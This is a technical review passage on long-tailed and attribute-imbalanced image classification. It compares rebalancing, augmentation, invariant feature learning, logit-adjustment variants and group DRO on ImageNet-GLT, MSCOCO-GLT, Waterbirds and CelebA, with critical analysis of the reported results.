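All four methods help when the training classes are imbalanced. On ImageNet-GLT they add 3.3 to 4.2 points under CLT and 2.3 to 3.8 under GLT. Logit adjustment and balanced softmax are based on the same theory, but their results differ by almost three points under CLT on MSCOCO-GLT. Menon and colleagues had warned that in neural networks, correcting the scores during training can give a different solution than correcting them afterwards.

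The accuracy gains from rebalancing are in the rare classes. Under CLT on ImageNet-GLT, cRT raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 14.39% to 26.67%, but lowered it on classes with more than 100 images from 59.34% to 56.55%. Precision fell from 56.65% to 41.47% on the rare classes and from 47.92% to 45.34% overall.

Because the test classes are equal in size, dividing accuracy by precision gives a rough idea of how often a classifier predicts a class relative to how often it should. Under standard training, it predicted rare classes about a quarter as often as it should have. After cRT, this rose to nearly two-thirds. Much of the improvement therefore comes from predicting rare classes more often, which is a real benefit given how rarely the original classifier predicted them. But the features cannot have become less dependent on background, because cRT freezes them.

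On ImageNet-GLT, the ALT and GLT protocols use the same test images and about the same number of training images. The only difference is that ALT divides the training images equally among the classes and GLT divides them unevenly. Standard training reaches 41.73% accuracy under ALT and 34.75% under GLT, so class imbalance lowers accuracy by about 7 points. cRT recovers 2.8 of these points and LDAM recovers 3.8. The rest of the loss is probably due to the lack of variety in the rare classes, since no formula based on class counts can add variety.

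### Why the ALT result is partly built in

Under ALT, cRT scored 41.59%, slightly below standard training. Tang and colleagues take such results as evidence that class rebalancing doesn't make a classifier robust to attribute bias. *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (2023) and Zhou and colleagues repeat the conclusion, but both reuse results from Tang and colleagues, so they don't confirm it independently.

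The conclusion is right, but the experiment was almost certain to support it, because every ALT training class in ImageNet-GLT has 114 images. Class-balanced and ordinary sampling therefore both draw each class with probability 1/1,000, and cRT only trains a new final layer on the same distribution.

Under ALT, logit adjustment subtracts the same number from every class's score, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. On MSCOCO-GLT, its ALT accuracy and precision are 50.17% and 50.94%, the same as with standard training.

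When every class has the same count, the n's in balanced softmax cancel and leave the ordinary softmax formula. Its scores are still 0.41 points lower than standard training on ImageNet-GLT and 0.45 lower on MSCOCO-GLT. Since the loss is the same, these gaps presumably come from random differences between training runs or small differences in the code, so they give a rough measure of the noise. The drops for cRT are smaller, at 0.14 and 0.20 points, so there is no sign that cRT did harm.

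A better test is to compare common attributes with rare ones in GLT, where the corrections have something to correct. The next table shows accuracy on the ImageNet-GLT test images, grouped by cluster size.

| Method | Largest two clusters | Middle two | Smallest two | Gap, largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.36 | 33.45 | 23.44 | 23.92 |
| cRT | 51.21 | 36.25 | 25.24 | 25.97 |
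| Logit adjustment | 52.25 | 36.12 | 25.04 | 27.21 |
| Balanced softmax | 50.58 | 35.74 | 24.96 | 25.62 |
| LDAM | 52.33 | 37.09 | 26.19 | 26.14 |

Every method raised accuracy on all three parts, but images with common attributes gained most, and their lead over images with rare attributes grew by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Accuracy on the smallest clusters stayed at about half of that on the largest. The setup did not guarantee that images with rare attributes would remain at a disadvantage, because the classes were uneven and the methods had an imbalance to correct.

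### The exceptions

LDAM is the main exception. On MSCOCO-GLT it raised accuracy under ALT from 50.17% to 55.52%, and precision from 50.94% to 56.21%. The test set has 2,900 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The accuracy gain of more than five points is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test images.

Class counts cannot explain this gain either, because the classes were equal in size. The other corrections have no effect on equal classes, but LDAM still makes the network separate them by a wider margin than standard training does, with the same margin for every class. Cao and colleagues note that earlier methods used a constant margin like this on balanced data, aiming to make predictions vary less within a class. LDAM also rescales the features and the final layer's weights to a fixed length. Any of this might help with unusual attributes, or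 simply make a better classifier.

The training schedule is another possible cause. Tang and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each training update) smoothly for most methods, but in steps for LDAM and for BBN, a network with two branches that sample the data differently. These are also the two rebalancing methods that clearly improved under ALT. BBN gained about 1.5 points on ImageNet-GLT and 1.7 on MSCOCO-GLT, but it also used a different network architecture. These causes can't be separated without a run of standard training on the stepped schedule.

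On ImageNet-GLT, LDAM gained only 0.9 points under ALT. Its accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the largest clusters and 0.9 on the middle ones, but fell by 0.2 on the smallest. BBN's accuracy changed by +4.0, +1.0 and −0.3 points, so neither method helped with rare attributes on this dataset. MSCOCO-GLT has no such breakdown because common and rare attributes occur in the same images. The cause of LDAM's much larger gain on MSCOCO-GLT remains unknown.

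### Clusters are not named attributes

A cluster is a group of images that a given network represents similarly. It may correspond to a background, a material, a camera angle or a mixture of these. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss*, argue that attributes have complicated boundaries because they combine and accumulate. They arrange the images of a class in trees instead of clusters, so that appearance changes gradually along each branch. In a tree of handwritten 2s, for example, one branch leads towards digits with a loop and another towards digits with an upturned tail. A person still has to look at the branches to identify what they represent.

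Tang and colleagues also clustered each class separately, which gives 6,000 clusters for 1,000 classes, so the clusters in one class don't correspond to those in another. The largest cluster of tractors may have nothing in common with the largest cluster of harvesters. But a spurious correlation depends on how often the same attribute occurs in different classes. ImageNet-GLT can therefore measure whether a classifier does worse on the less common images of a class, but it cannot show that a field in the background made the classifier predict "tractor".

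Training a method on similar clusters could also give it an advantage in this test. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed offset of logit adjustment with one that a small network calculates for each image. The network learns from extra images balanced across classes and across six k-means clusters per class, much like the test set. Even without editing backgrounds, this method reached 49.46% under ALT on ImageNet-GLT, against 41.73% for standard training. This result suggests that score corrections can help with attribute imbalance if they vary from image to image, but the other methods were not trained on such balanced images.

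### Rare images may simply be harder

Under ALT, a network with standard training classified 56.95% of images correctly in the largest clusters and 28.12% in the smallest. The gap may arise because the network saw few training images like those in the small clusters. Small clusters may also collect photographs in which the object is tiny, partly hidden or easily confused with another class, which could be hard to classify even with many similar training images.

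Tang and colleagues have no baseline for separating the two explanations, because both of their ImageNet-GLT training sets keep the 70/20/10 split. Training on equal numbers of images from each cluster would provide one. If most of the 29-point gap remained, rarity would not be its main cause.

The same uncertainty affects the fall in accuracy from CLT to GLT, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign that attribute imbalance is a greater challenge than class imbalance. For standard training, the fall is from 42.52% to 34.75%. Weighting the three GLT accuracies by their clusters' shares of the CLT test set gives

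0.7 × 47.36 + 0.2 × 33.45 + 0.1 × 23.44 = 42.2

which nearly reproduces the CLT score. The fall therefore reflects the larger share of test images from clusters on which the classifier was already weak, and it would look the same whether those images were hard because they were rare or for some other reason.

The selection rule for MSCOCO-GLT may have a similar side effect. When the running totals are empty, the rule picks the image with the most attribute labels, because that image makes the totals most even. Starting from heavily labelled images could produce a test set that differs from the training data in more than its mix of attributes, for instance by favouring large, clearly visible objects.

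### No protocol isolates the background

Attributes include colour, pose and lighting as well as background, so a higher ALT score could come from better handling of any of them. MSCOCO-GLT crops each photograph to a single object, which removes much of its surroundings, so background probably matters less there than pose or colour. Chen and colleagues' test swaps only the background and keeps the object, so a drop in accuracy has far fewer possible causes.

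One comparison from Zhou and colleagues comes closer to isolating the background, though in training rather than in testing. They altered the extra images that guide their small network, removing the object from some and replacing or distorting the background in others. This raised accuracy under ALT on ImageNet-GLT from 49.46% to 51.12%, which suggests that background accounts for some of the errors under ALT. However, the test images also vary in every other attribute.

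## RandAugment, mixup and invariant features on the same two benchmarks

Rebalancing changes only how much each image counts. Tang and colleagues also tested RandAugment and mixup, which alter the training images, and their own method, invariant feature learning, on the same two benchmarks. Unlike corrections for class counts, these methods can still have an effect under ALT, where every class has the same number of training images.

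### RandAugment helped, but mixup often did not

All the networks trained on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, so the comparison shows what RandAugment and mixup add to this light augmentation. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT | MSCOCO-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.52 | 34.75 | 41.73 | 72.34 | 63.79 | 50.17 |
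| Mixup | 38.81 | 31.55 | 42.11 | 74.22 | 64.45 | 48.90 |
| RandAugment | 46.40 | 38.24 | 46.29 | 76.81 | 67.71 | 53.69 |

RandAugment raised accuracy in all six tests, by 3.5 to 4.6 points. It also raised precision, from 47.92% to 52.13% under CLT on ImageNet-GLT, whereas cRT, which retrains the final layer, had lowered it. RandAugment added 5.6 points on classes with more than 100 images but only 0.8 on classes with fewer than 20, where accuracy rose from 14.39% to 15.20%. cRT had raised accuracy on the same rare classes to 26.67%. RandAugment alters the few photographs in a rare class but doesn't add new objects or settings.

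Mixup lowered accuracy on ImageNet-GLT by 3.7 points under CLT and 3.2 under GLT. Its gain of 0.4 points under ALT is no larger than the differences seen earlier between runs with the same loss. On MSCOCO-GLT it helped under CLT and GLT but lost 1.3 points under ALT. Tang and colleagues write that augmentation can improve results under all three protocols, which is true of RandAugment but not of mixup. Yang and colleagues later re-ran the methods on ImageNet-GLT and found the same pattern. Under GLT, standard training reached 34.32%, mixup 32.23% and RandAugment 38.03%.

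Under CLT on ImageNet-GLT, mixup roughly halved accuracy on the rare classes, from 14.39% to 7.09%, while accuracy on the common classes stayed at about 59%. Mixup did not lower overall accuracy on this benchmark when the classes were balanced, so the loss probably comes from class imbalance rather than from attributes. Mixup also lowered accuracy under ALT on MSCOCO-GLT, but class imbalance can't explain that loss because the classes there were balanced too.

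### Images with rare attributes gained least

If RandAugment weakened the link between attribute and class, results should have improved most on images with unusual attributes, because those are the images on which the link misleads the classifier. A higher ALT score alone does not show this, so the next table divides the ALT results on ImageNet-GLT by cluster size.

| Method | Largest two clusters | Middle two | Smallest two | Gap, largest to smallest | Smallest divided by largest |
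|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.95 | 40.11 | 28.12 | 28.8 | 0.49 |
| Mixup | 58.71 | 40.09 | 27.52 | 31.2 | 0.47 |
| RandAugment | 62.35 | 45.04 | 31.47 | 30.9 | 0.50 |

RandAugment raised accuracy by 5.4 points on the largest clusters and 3.35 on the smallest, so the gap grew by about two points. The ratio of accuracy on the smallest clusters to accuracy on the largest improved very slightly, from 0.49 to 0.50, but RandAugment removed an eighth of the errors on the largest clusters and only a twentieth of those on the smallest.

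Comparing odds gives equal weight to correct answers and errors. The odds of a correct answer were 3.4 times as high on the largest clusters as on the smallest with standard training, and 3.6 times as high with RandAugment. None of these measures shows that RandAugment clearly weakened the link between cluster size and accuracy. Images in small clusters may be harder to classify, so some of the gap may remain under any training method, but that would not explain why it grew.

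Tang and colleagues got almost the same result by changing the network. A three-branch network from RIDE, a method that combines several classifiers, reached 46.32% under ALT with ordinary training, compared with 46.29% for RandAugment. The full RIDE method reached 47.24%, and its gap between the largest and smallest clusters was 30.9 points, the same as RandAugment's. RIDE does not change the background or any other attribute of an image, so the most likely explanation is that RandAugment, too, produced a better classifier in general.

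This fits how RandAugment works, since it tilts and recolours the tractor and the field together. Recolouring might weaken a link between, say, white feathers and doves, but the clusters do not separate colour from other attributes. CutMix seems to change the mix of attributes just as little. Chen and colleagues scored ImageNet images by how rare their attributes are and found that CutMix hardly changed the standard deviation of the scores (36.8, against 37.6 before). Drawing images with rare attributes more often reduced it to 29.3.

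Unlike the other methods in these comparisons, Shi and colleagues' context-shift augmentation changes the setting, by blending backgrounds from common classes into images of rare ones. Zhou and colleagues report that it reached 43.03% under ALT on ImageNet-GLT, only 1.3 points above standard training and well below RandAugment. But all classes are equally common under ALT, which limits what the method can do. Under GLT, where some classes are more common than others, it reached 37.22%, still one point below RandAugment.

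### How invariant feature learning works

Invariant feature learning is meant to remove the attributes from the features. The attributes are unlabelled, so the method first has to estimate which images have unusual ones.

The network trains normally for the first 60 of 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Tang and colleagues then use its confidence in the correct class as a sign of how common an image's attributes are. In their formula for P(Y | c, a), they treat the evidence from the object and the class's share of the data as constant within a class. Only the attribute-bias term can then make confidence differ between two tractor images, so a tractor image with low confidence should have rare attributes.

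The next step creates a second version of the training data. Each version is called an environment, and the original data form the first. In the second, the 20% of images in each class with the lowest confidence make up 80% of the class, so each of them is 16 times as likely to appear as any of the class's other images.

The tractor example shows the ideal case, in which confidence depends only on the background. The 180 least confident of the 900 tractors include all 90 that stand outside fields, plus 90 in fields. In the second environment, the share of tractors in fields falls from 90% to 60%. Among the 100 harvesters, the 20 least confident all stand in fields, because the network mistakes harvesters in fields for tractors. The share of harvesters in fields therefore rises from 50% to 87.5%. Fields are 1.8 times as common among tractors as among harvesters in the first environment, but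 about 1.5 times as common among harvesters as among tractors in the second, so a network that must do well in both gains little from using the field.

The last step adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

L = L_cls + α × ‖f(x) − C_y‖

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for image x, and C_y is the average of these features over class y in both environments. If a feature depends on the field, its value differs between tractors in fields and tractors elsewhere, so some tractors must be far from C_y. The penalty shrinks when the features don't depend on the field. Its weight α is zero for the first 60 epochs, then 0.001, and later 0.005. The method rebuilds the second environment every 20 epochs as the network's confidence changes.

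The weak point is treating low confidence as a sign of rarity. Confidence may also be low because a tractor is tiny or half hidden, or because the image is wrongly labelled. Tang and colleagues defend their choice by showing that confidence rises as an image's features get closer to the class centre, but an image that is difficult for any other reason could also lie far from the centre. The smallest classes have hardly anything to resample, since 20% of four images is less than one.

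Yang and colleagues build the second environment without using confidence, by sampling evenly from each class and each branch of their trees of similar images. They also allow a class several centres. "Garage" includes views from outside, views of an empty interior and views of an interior with a car, and pulling all of these towards one point could make the features worse. In their runs on ImageNet-GLT, their method reached 45.76% under CLT and 37.97% under GLT, against 45.03% and 37.24% for the original method. The gain is small for a change to both the environments and the loss, so confidence may be a good enough basis for building the environments.

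### Why a single environment hurts

The idea of comparing environments comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that let the same classifier work best in every environment. The class-centre penalty is older and originally used only one environment. Tang and colleagues used ImageNet-GLT to test how much the second environment matters.

| Training | CLT | GLT | ALT |
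|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.52 | 34.75 | 41.73 |
| Centre penalty, one environment | 39.74 | 32.82 | 39.99 |
| Centre penalty, two environments | 45.97 | 37.96 | 45.89 |
| Centre penalty, three environments | 46.06 | 38.32 | 45.95 |
| Original IRM penalty, two environments | 43.70 | 36.03 | 44.47 |

With one environment, the penalty lowered accuracy under every protocol. Tang and colleagues explain that if 90% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, the centre of the class is mostly yellow, so pulling images towards it makes the network rely on yellow even more. Adding a second environment turned a loss of about two points under ALT into a gain of about four. A third environment added very little. The original IRM penalty also helped, though less, and training with it failed in two runs out of five.

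The second environment might help simply because it shows the network more difficult images. Two other methods that emphasise such images did not help. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies with confidence, reached 39.58% under ALT. Learning from failure, which trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and emphasises the images that the biased network gets wrong, reached 40.14%. Both scores are below that of standard training, but Tang and colleagues ran the methods with default settings, which may not have suited the data. The comparison lacks a run with both environments and no penalty, which would be a better check.

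The method also seems to help with class imbalance. Adding it to logit adjustment raised accuracy under CLT from 46.53% to 49.26%, and on the rarest classes from 31.53% to 36.88%. Tang and colleagues also plotted the features of tractors and harvesters on a two-dimensional map, where the region in which the two classes overlap shrank. This plot is the only evidence about a named background in these experiments, and it covers a single pair of classes.

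### Combining it with augmentation

Augmentation and invariant features together did better than either alone. These results are again on ImageNet-GLT, and the last two columns compare the largest and smallest clusters under ALT.

| Method | CLT | GLT | ALT | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features | 45.97 | 37.96 | 45.89 | 29.9 | 0.51 |
| Mixup and invariant features | 51.43 | 43.00 | 50.24 | 30.5 | 0.54 |
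| RandAugment and invariant features | 53.40 | 44.90 | 52.14 | 29.9 | 0.56 |

Under ALT, RandAugment alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points and invariant features alone by 4.2, but together they raised it by 10.4. Under CLT, mixup lowered accuracy by 3.7 points by itself but raised it by 5.5 when added to invariant features. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal with their version of the method. On MSCOCO-GLT, under GLT, invariant features reached 68.83% with mixup and 68.16% with RandAugment. Tang and colleagues suggest that mixup helps there by smoothing the boundaries between the very large "person" class and the others.

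The amount of training may explain part of the reversal on ImageNet-GLT. If each of the last 40 epochs runs through both environments, the network processes the equivalent of 140 epochs of images instead of 100, and a network trained on blended images may need the extra training. Extra training can't fully explain the results for invariant features, because adding a third environment hardly changed accuracy, though it would have increased training further.

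The ratio of 0.56 is the best sign so far that a method specifically helped images with rare attributes. Adding invariant features to RandAugment gained 6.0 points on the smallest clusters and 5.0 on the largest under ALT, but under GLT it gained 5.8 on the smallest and 7.0 on the largest. The combined method does much better than standard training on images with rare attributes, but it also does much better on all the others, and its gap under ALT is still about one point wider.

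### Correcting the score of each image

Invariant feature learning never calculates how biased an image is. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning*, try to do this directly, starting from the assumption behind ordinary logit adjustment. If the test classes are equal in size, Bayes' theorem gives

P_test(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × ( P_test(x | y) / P_train(x | y) ) × 1 / P_train(y)

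Ordinary logit adjustment keeps the last factor and sets the middle one to 1, which amounts to assuming that each class looks the same in training and test images. Class and attribute-aware logit adjustment, or CALA, keeps both. During training it replaces the network's score f_y(x) for each class with

g_y(x) = f_y(x) + τ₁ log P_train(y) + τ₂ log ( P_train(x | y) / P_test(x | y) )

and then applies the usual softmax loss, −log( e^(g_y(x)) / Σ_k e^(g_k(x)) ), where y is the correct class. The numbers τ₁ and τ₂ set the strength of the two corrections.

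Suppose half the tractors and half the harvesters in the test photographs stand in fields. For an image with a field, the density ratio P_train(x | y) / P_test(x | y) is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for tractor and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for harvester. With both strengths at 1, the corrections favour tractor by 9 × 1.8 = 16.2 to 1 during training. To get a low loss on a harvester in a field, the network has to find enough evidence in the object to overcome those odds. Removing the corrections at test time leaves the evidence from the object. In principle, this removes the attribute bias as cleanly as logit adjustment removes the class bias.

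In practice nobody knows P_test(x | y). The first version of the method, Heuristic-CALA, estimates the density ratio from the images whose features are most similar to those of x, usually 20 to 100 of them:

ratio for class y ≈ (average predicted probability of y among the neighbours) / (share of y among the neighbours' labels)

The labels come from training data augmented with mixup, which stand in for the test data. For example, if half of an image's neighbours are harvesters but the network gives "harvester" an average probability of 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The correction lowers the harvester score during training, so the network must learn a higher score to classify this image as a harvester. If the neighbourhood included the whole training set, the correction would be the same for every image, much as in ordinary logit adjustment.

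This probably does not estimate what the formula needs. Mixup blends existing photographs, so if 90% of the tractors are in fields, fields will dominate the blends too. The ratio measures whether the network predicts a class too rarely in some neighbourhood. A classifier that relied on the field exactly as much as the training data warrant would predict harvesters in fields about as often as they occur there, so the ratio would be close to 1 even though the bias remained.

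Heuristic-CALA nevertheless performed well. On ImageNet-GLT, it reached 54.13% under CLT, 44.71% under GLT and 51.88% under ALT. On MSCOCO-GLT, the corresponding figures were 79.14%, 69.04% and 56.67%. On Waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method. Regardless of what the ratio measures, the Waterbirds result is more direct evidence of a weaker link with the background than any ALT score.

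Zhou, Wu and Yang also removed each correction in turn and measured accuracy under GLT.

| Version | ImageNet-GLT | MSCOCO-GLT |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 44.71 | 69.04 |
| Without the class correction | 42.51 | 67.49 |
| Without the density ratio | 37.80 | 66.17 |

The density ratio appears to matter most, since removing it loses 6.9 points on ImageNet-GLT. But the accuracy and precision in the bottom row match Tang and colleagues' published results for logit adjustment to the second decimal place, so the numbers probably come from there rather than from a new run. If so, the 6.9 points also include the effect of every other difference between the two teams' training, and the density ratio may account for less of the loss.

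The comparison also lists invariant feature learning without augmentation, at 37.96% under GLT. The method had reached 44.90% with RandAugment, slightly more than Heuristic-CALA. Tang and colleagues had reached 49.80% by also adding a three-branch network and the LDAM loss.

### Learning the correction from balanced images

The second version, Meta-CALA, uses a small neural network to estimate the density ratio. The network takes 42 measurements of each image, such as the loss, the prediction's uncertainty and how these compare with those of neighbouring images. It learns from auxiliary images with balanced classes and attributes, in a cycle of three steps. First, the classifier makes a trial update with the current corrections. The network then adjusts those corrections so that the trial classifier would do better on the balanced images. Finally, the classifier makes its real update with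 the new corrections.

To balance the auxiliary images, Zhou, Wu and Yang divide each class into six k-means clusters, using features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and take two training images from each cluster. Tang and colleagues built the ImageNet-GLT test set with almost the same recipe. Meta-CALA therefore learns to do well on a distribution much like the one in the test, which the other methods in the table never see. (How one takes twelve different images from a class of four is unclear.)

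The similarity between Meta-CALA's method and the way the test set was built does not seem to explain much of the result. Meta-CALA reached 52.76% under ALT on ImageNet-GLT, less than one point above Heuristic-CALA, which uses no clusters. Its advantage was larger on MSCOCO-GLT, at 58.99% against 56.67%, even though that test set relies on human attribute labels. Balanced images may help on both benchmarks without any match to the test.

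Zhou and colleagues' causal logit perturbation, which learns an offset for each image, uses the same three-step cycle with ten measurements instead of 42. Its auxiliary images come from a separate balanced collection, ten per cluster. Covering all 1,000 classes would require 60,000 images, more than half the size of the training set. The method then edits the auxiliary images in two ways.

Factual edits keep the object and its label but replace or distort the background, for example with noise or part of an image from another class. Counterfactual edits remove the object and fill the hole with grey, noise or more background. A tractor photograph without its tractor is labelled "not tractor", with a loss of −log(1 − P(tractor)), which is high when the classifier still predicts "tractor" from the field alone. A separate program finds the object, and the edits cut along a rectangle around it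 because a tractor-shaped hole would reveal the class. The method also adds a penalty when small changes to background pixels would change the predicted probability of the class.

A version without the edits shows what they contribute. The table gives accuracy on both benchmarks.

| Method | ImageNet-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT | MSCOCO-GLT: CLT | GLT | ALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.52 | 34.75 | 41.73 | 72.34 | 63.79 | 50.17 |
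| Learned offsets, no edits | 50.87 | 41.56 | 49.46 | 77.71 | 67.92 | 55.76 |
| Full method | 52.01 | 43.03 | 51.12 | 78.83 | 68.87 | 56.89 |

Under ALT on ImageNet-GLT, the full method gained 9.4 points over standard training, and 7.7 of those points came without any edits. On this benchmark, the edits added 1.7 points under ALT and 1.5 under GLT, compared with 1.1 under CLT, where the attributes don't change. One would expect this order if the edits made the classifier less dependent on background, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gains from the edits on MSCOCO-GLT, which crops out most of the background, don't follow this order.

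Factual edits generally worked better than counterfactual ones. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, the error rate was 21.9% without edits, 19.1% to 19.7% with counterfactual edits, and 18.3% to 19.1% with factual ones. The best combination lowered it to 18.0%. On Waterbirds, the edits raised worst-group accuracy from 90.1% to 91.8%. The auxiliary images for Waterbirds already included ten from each group, so even the version without edits had examples of birds on unusual backgrounds.

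The published scores need some caution. The two papers from 2025 share a first author and copy many of their comparison figures, but one reports an ALT accuracy of 43.65% on ImageNet-GLT for RISDA, a method that augments features instead of images, and the other reports 47.33%. This difference is larger than the effect of the background edits.

### The fall from CLT to GLT hardly changes

Neither 2025 paper breaks down its results by cluster size. The drop in accuracy from CLT to GLT can be used as a substitute, because the two protocols share a training set and differ only in the attributes of the test images.

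| Method | ImageNet-GLT: CLT | GLT | Fall | GLT as a share of CLT | MSCOCO-GLT: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.52 | 34.75 | 7.8 | 82% | 8.6 |
| Mixup | 38.81 | 31.55 | 7.3 | 81% | 9.8 |
| RandAugment | 46.40 | 38.24 | 8.2 | 82% | 9.1 |
| Invariant features | 45.97 | 37.96 | 8.0 | 83% | 9.0 |
| RandAugment and invariant features | 53.40 | 44.90 | 8.5 | 84% | 9.6 |
| Heuristic-CALA | 54.13 | 44.71 | 9.4 | 83% | 10.1 |
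| Meta-CALA | 55.14 | 45.83 | 9.3 | 83% | 9.0 |
| Causal logit perturbation | 52.01 | 43.03 | 9.0 | 83% | 10.0 |

On ImageNet-GLT, accuracy under CLT ranges from 39% to 55% across methods, but the drop in accuracy stays between 7.3 and 9.4 points. Mixup, the least accurate method, has the smallest drop.

The fall is closely related to the gap between clusters. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on the largest, middle and smallest clusters, the 70/20/10 split under CLT and the equal split under GLT give

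fall ≈ 0.37 A₁ − 0.13 A₂ − 0.23 A₃

The fall from CLT to GLT accuracy shrinks only if images with rarer attributes gain more than those with common ones. On ImageNet-GLT, no method in the table that beat standard training reduced the fall. The original IRM penalty and the centre penalty with three environments reduced it by 0.1 points or less, but neither beat standard training. GLT accuracy was at most 84% of CLT accuracy, for RandAugment with invariant features, compared with 82% for standard training.

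Not all later papers on long-tailed recognition use these benchmarks. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) and *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry* (2026) both test on ImageNet-LT, iNaturalist and long-tailed versions of CIFAR, none of which is designed to change the mix of attributes between training and test.

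## Waterbirds and CelebA: rebalancing when the attribute is known

Waterbirds and CelebA label one suspected attribute in every image, so researchers can measure accuracy for each combination of class and attribute, and can balance these groups as well as the classes. Scores on ImageNet-GLT show that a classifier does worse on unusual images of a class, but not which attribute is responsible.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another collection. The classifier must distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds are in a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each class are on water and half on land. CelebA consists of ordinary photographs of celebrities' faces. Here the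 class is hair colour, blond or not, and the attribute is the dataset's label "male" or "female".

| Class | Training images | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,682 | 3,498 on land, 184 on water |
| Waterbird | 1,113 | 56 on land, 1,057 on water |
| Not blond | 138,503 | 71,629 women, 66,874 men |
| Blond | 24,267 | 22,880 women, 1,387 men |

(Some later papers swap the words "landbird" and "waterbird" when they print these counts, but the smallest group is waterbirds on land.)

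### What class balancing leaves in place

In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1. Class balancing removes this imbalance but still leaves 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds on water. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of each class and wrong for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Group balancing puts half of each class on each background, so the background no longer predicts the class. But doing this by discarding images leaves only 56 in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

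The next table gives the odds that follow from the attribute alone, as in the tractor example.

| Training data | Water: waterbird | Land: landbird | Male: not blond | Female: blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7 | 62 | 48 | 0.32 |
| Classes balanced | 19 | 19 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| Groups balanced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Waterbirds, class balancing lowers the odds against a waterbird on land from 62:1 to 19:1. It also raises the odds against a landbird on water from 5.7:1 to 19:1, because landbirds lose the advantage of being the more common class.

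CelebA has the stronger class imbalance, at 5.7 to 1, and blond men make up less than 1% of the images. They are rare because few people in the dataset are blond and 94% of those few are women. The non-blond class is divided almost evenly between men and women. Class balancing therefore cuts the ratio of non-blond to blond men from 48 to 8.4 without creating a comparable problem for another group, so it should help more on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

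### Minimising the loss of the worst group

In standard training on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the images in the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. If the four groups have average losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, only the third group affects the objective until its loss falls below another group's.

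Training on the single worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give every group a weight q_g, which grows exponentially with the group's loss. The algorithm rescales the weights to sum to 1 after each change, then multiplies the network's update by the weight of the image's group. The method needs a group label for every training image, but none at test time.

With ordinary training settings, group DRO often had little loss left to reduce, because the networks fitted every training image and even the worst group's training loss was close to zero. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% and standard training 60.0%. A much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every image, raised group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.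 The same penalty lowered standard training to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, since a network that can't fit every image under standard training fits the groups that contribute least to the average loss poorly.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5% on Waterbirds and 87.8% on CelebA.

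They then searched over more training settings and added a comparison with reweighting, which here meant drawing images from each group equally often.

| Training | Waterbirds: worst group | Average | CelebA: worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.7 | 97.0 | 47.8 | 94.9 |
| Groups drawn equally | 88.0 | 95.1 | 83.3 | 92.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

The averages here weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure accuracy on photographs where the background is still a useful cue. A classifier that stopped using that cue should lose a little average accuracy and gain a lot in the minority groups, as the table shows. On Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 33 percentage points to 2. RandAugment, by contrast, raised accuracy on all parts of ImageNet-GLT but widened the gap between them.

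### Throwing images away works nearly as well

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with much simpler methods that balance either classes or groups, by discarding images (subsampling) or by changing how often the network sees each image (reweighting). They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

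| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 |

Balancing groups worked better than balancing classes on both datasets. Class reweighting gained 3.2 points on CelebA and 0.6 on Waterbirds, as expected from the odds, though the standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.7 points. Group subsampling performed as well as group DRO, within the noise, while using under 5% of the images.

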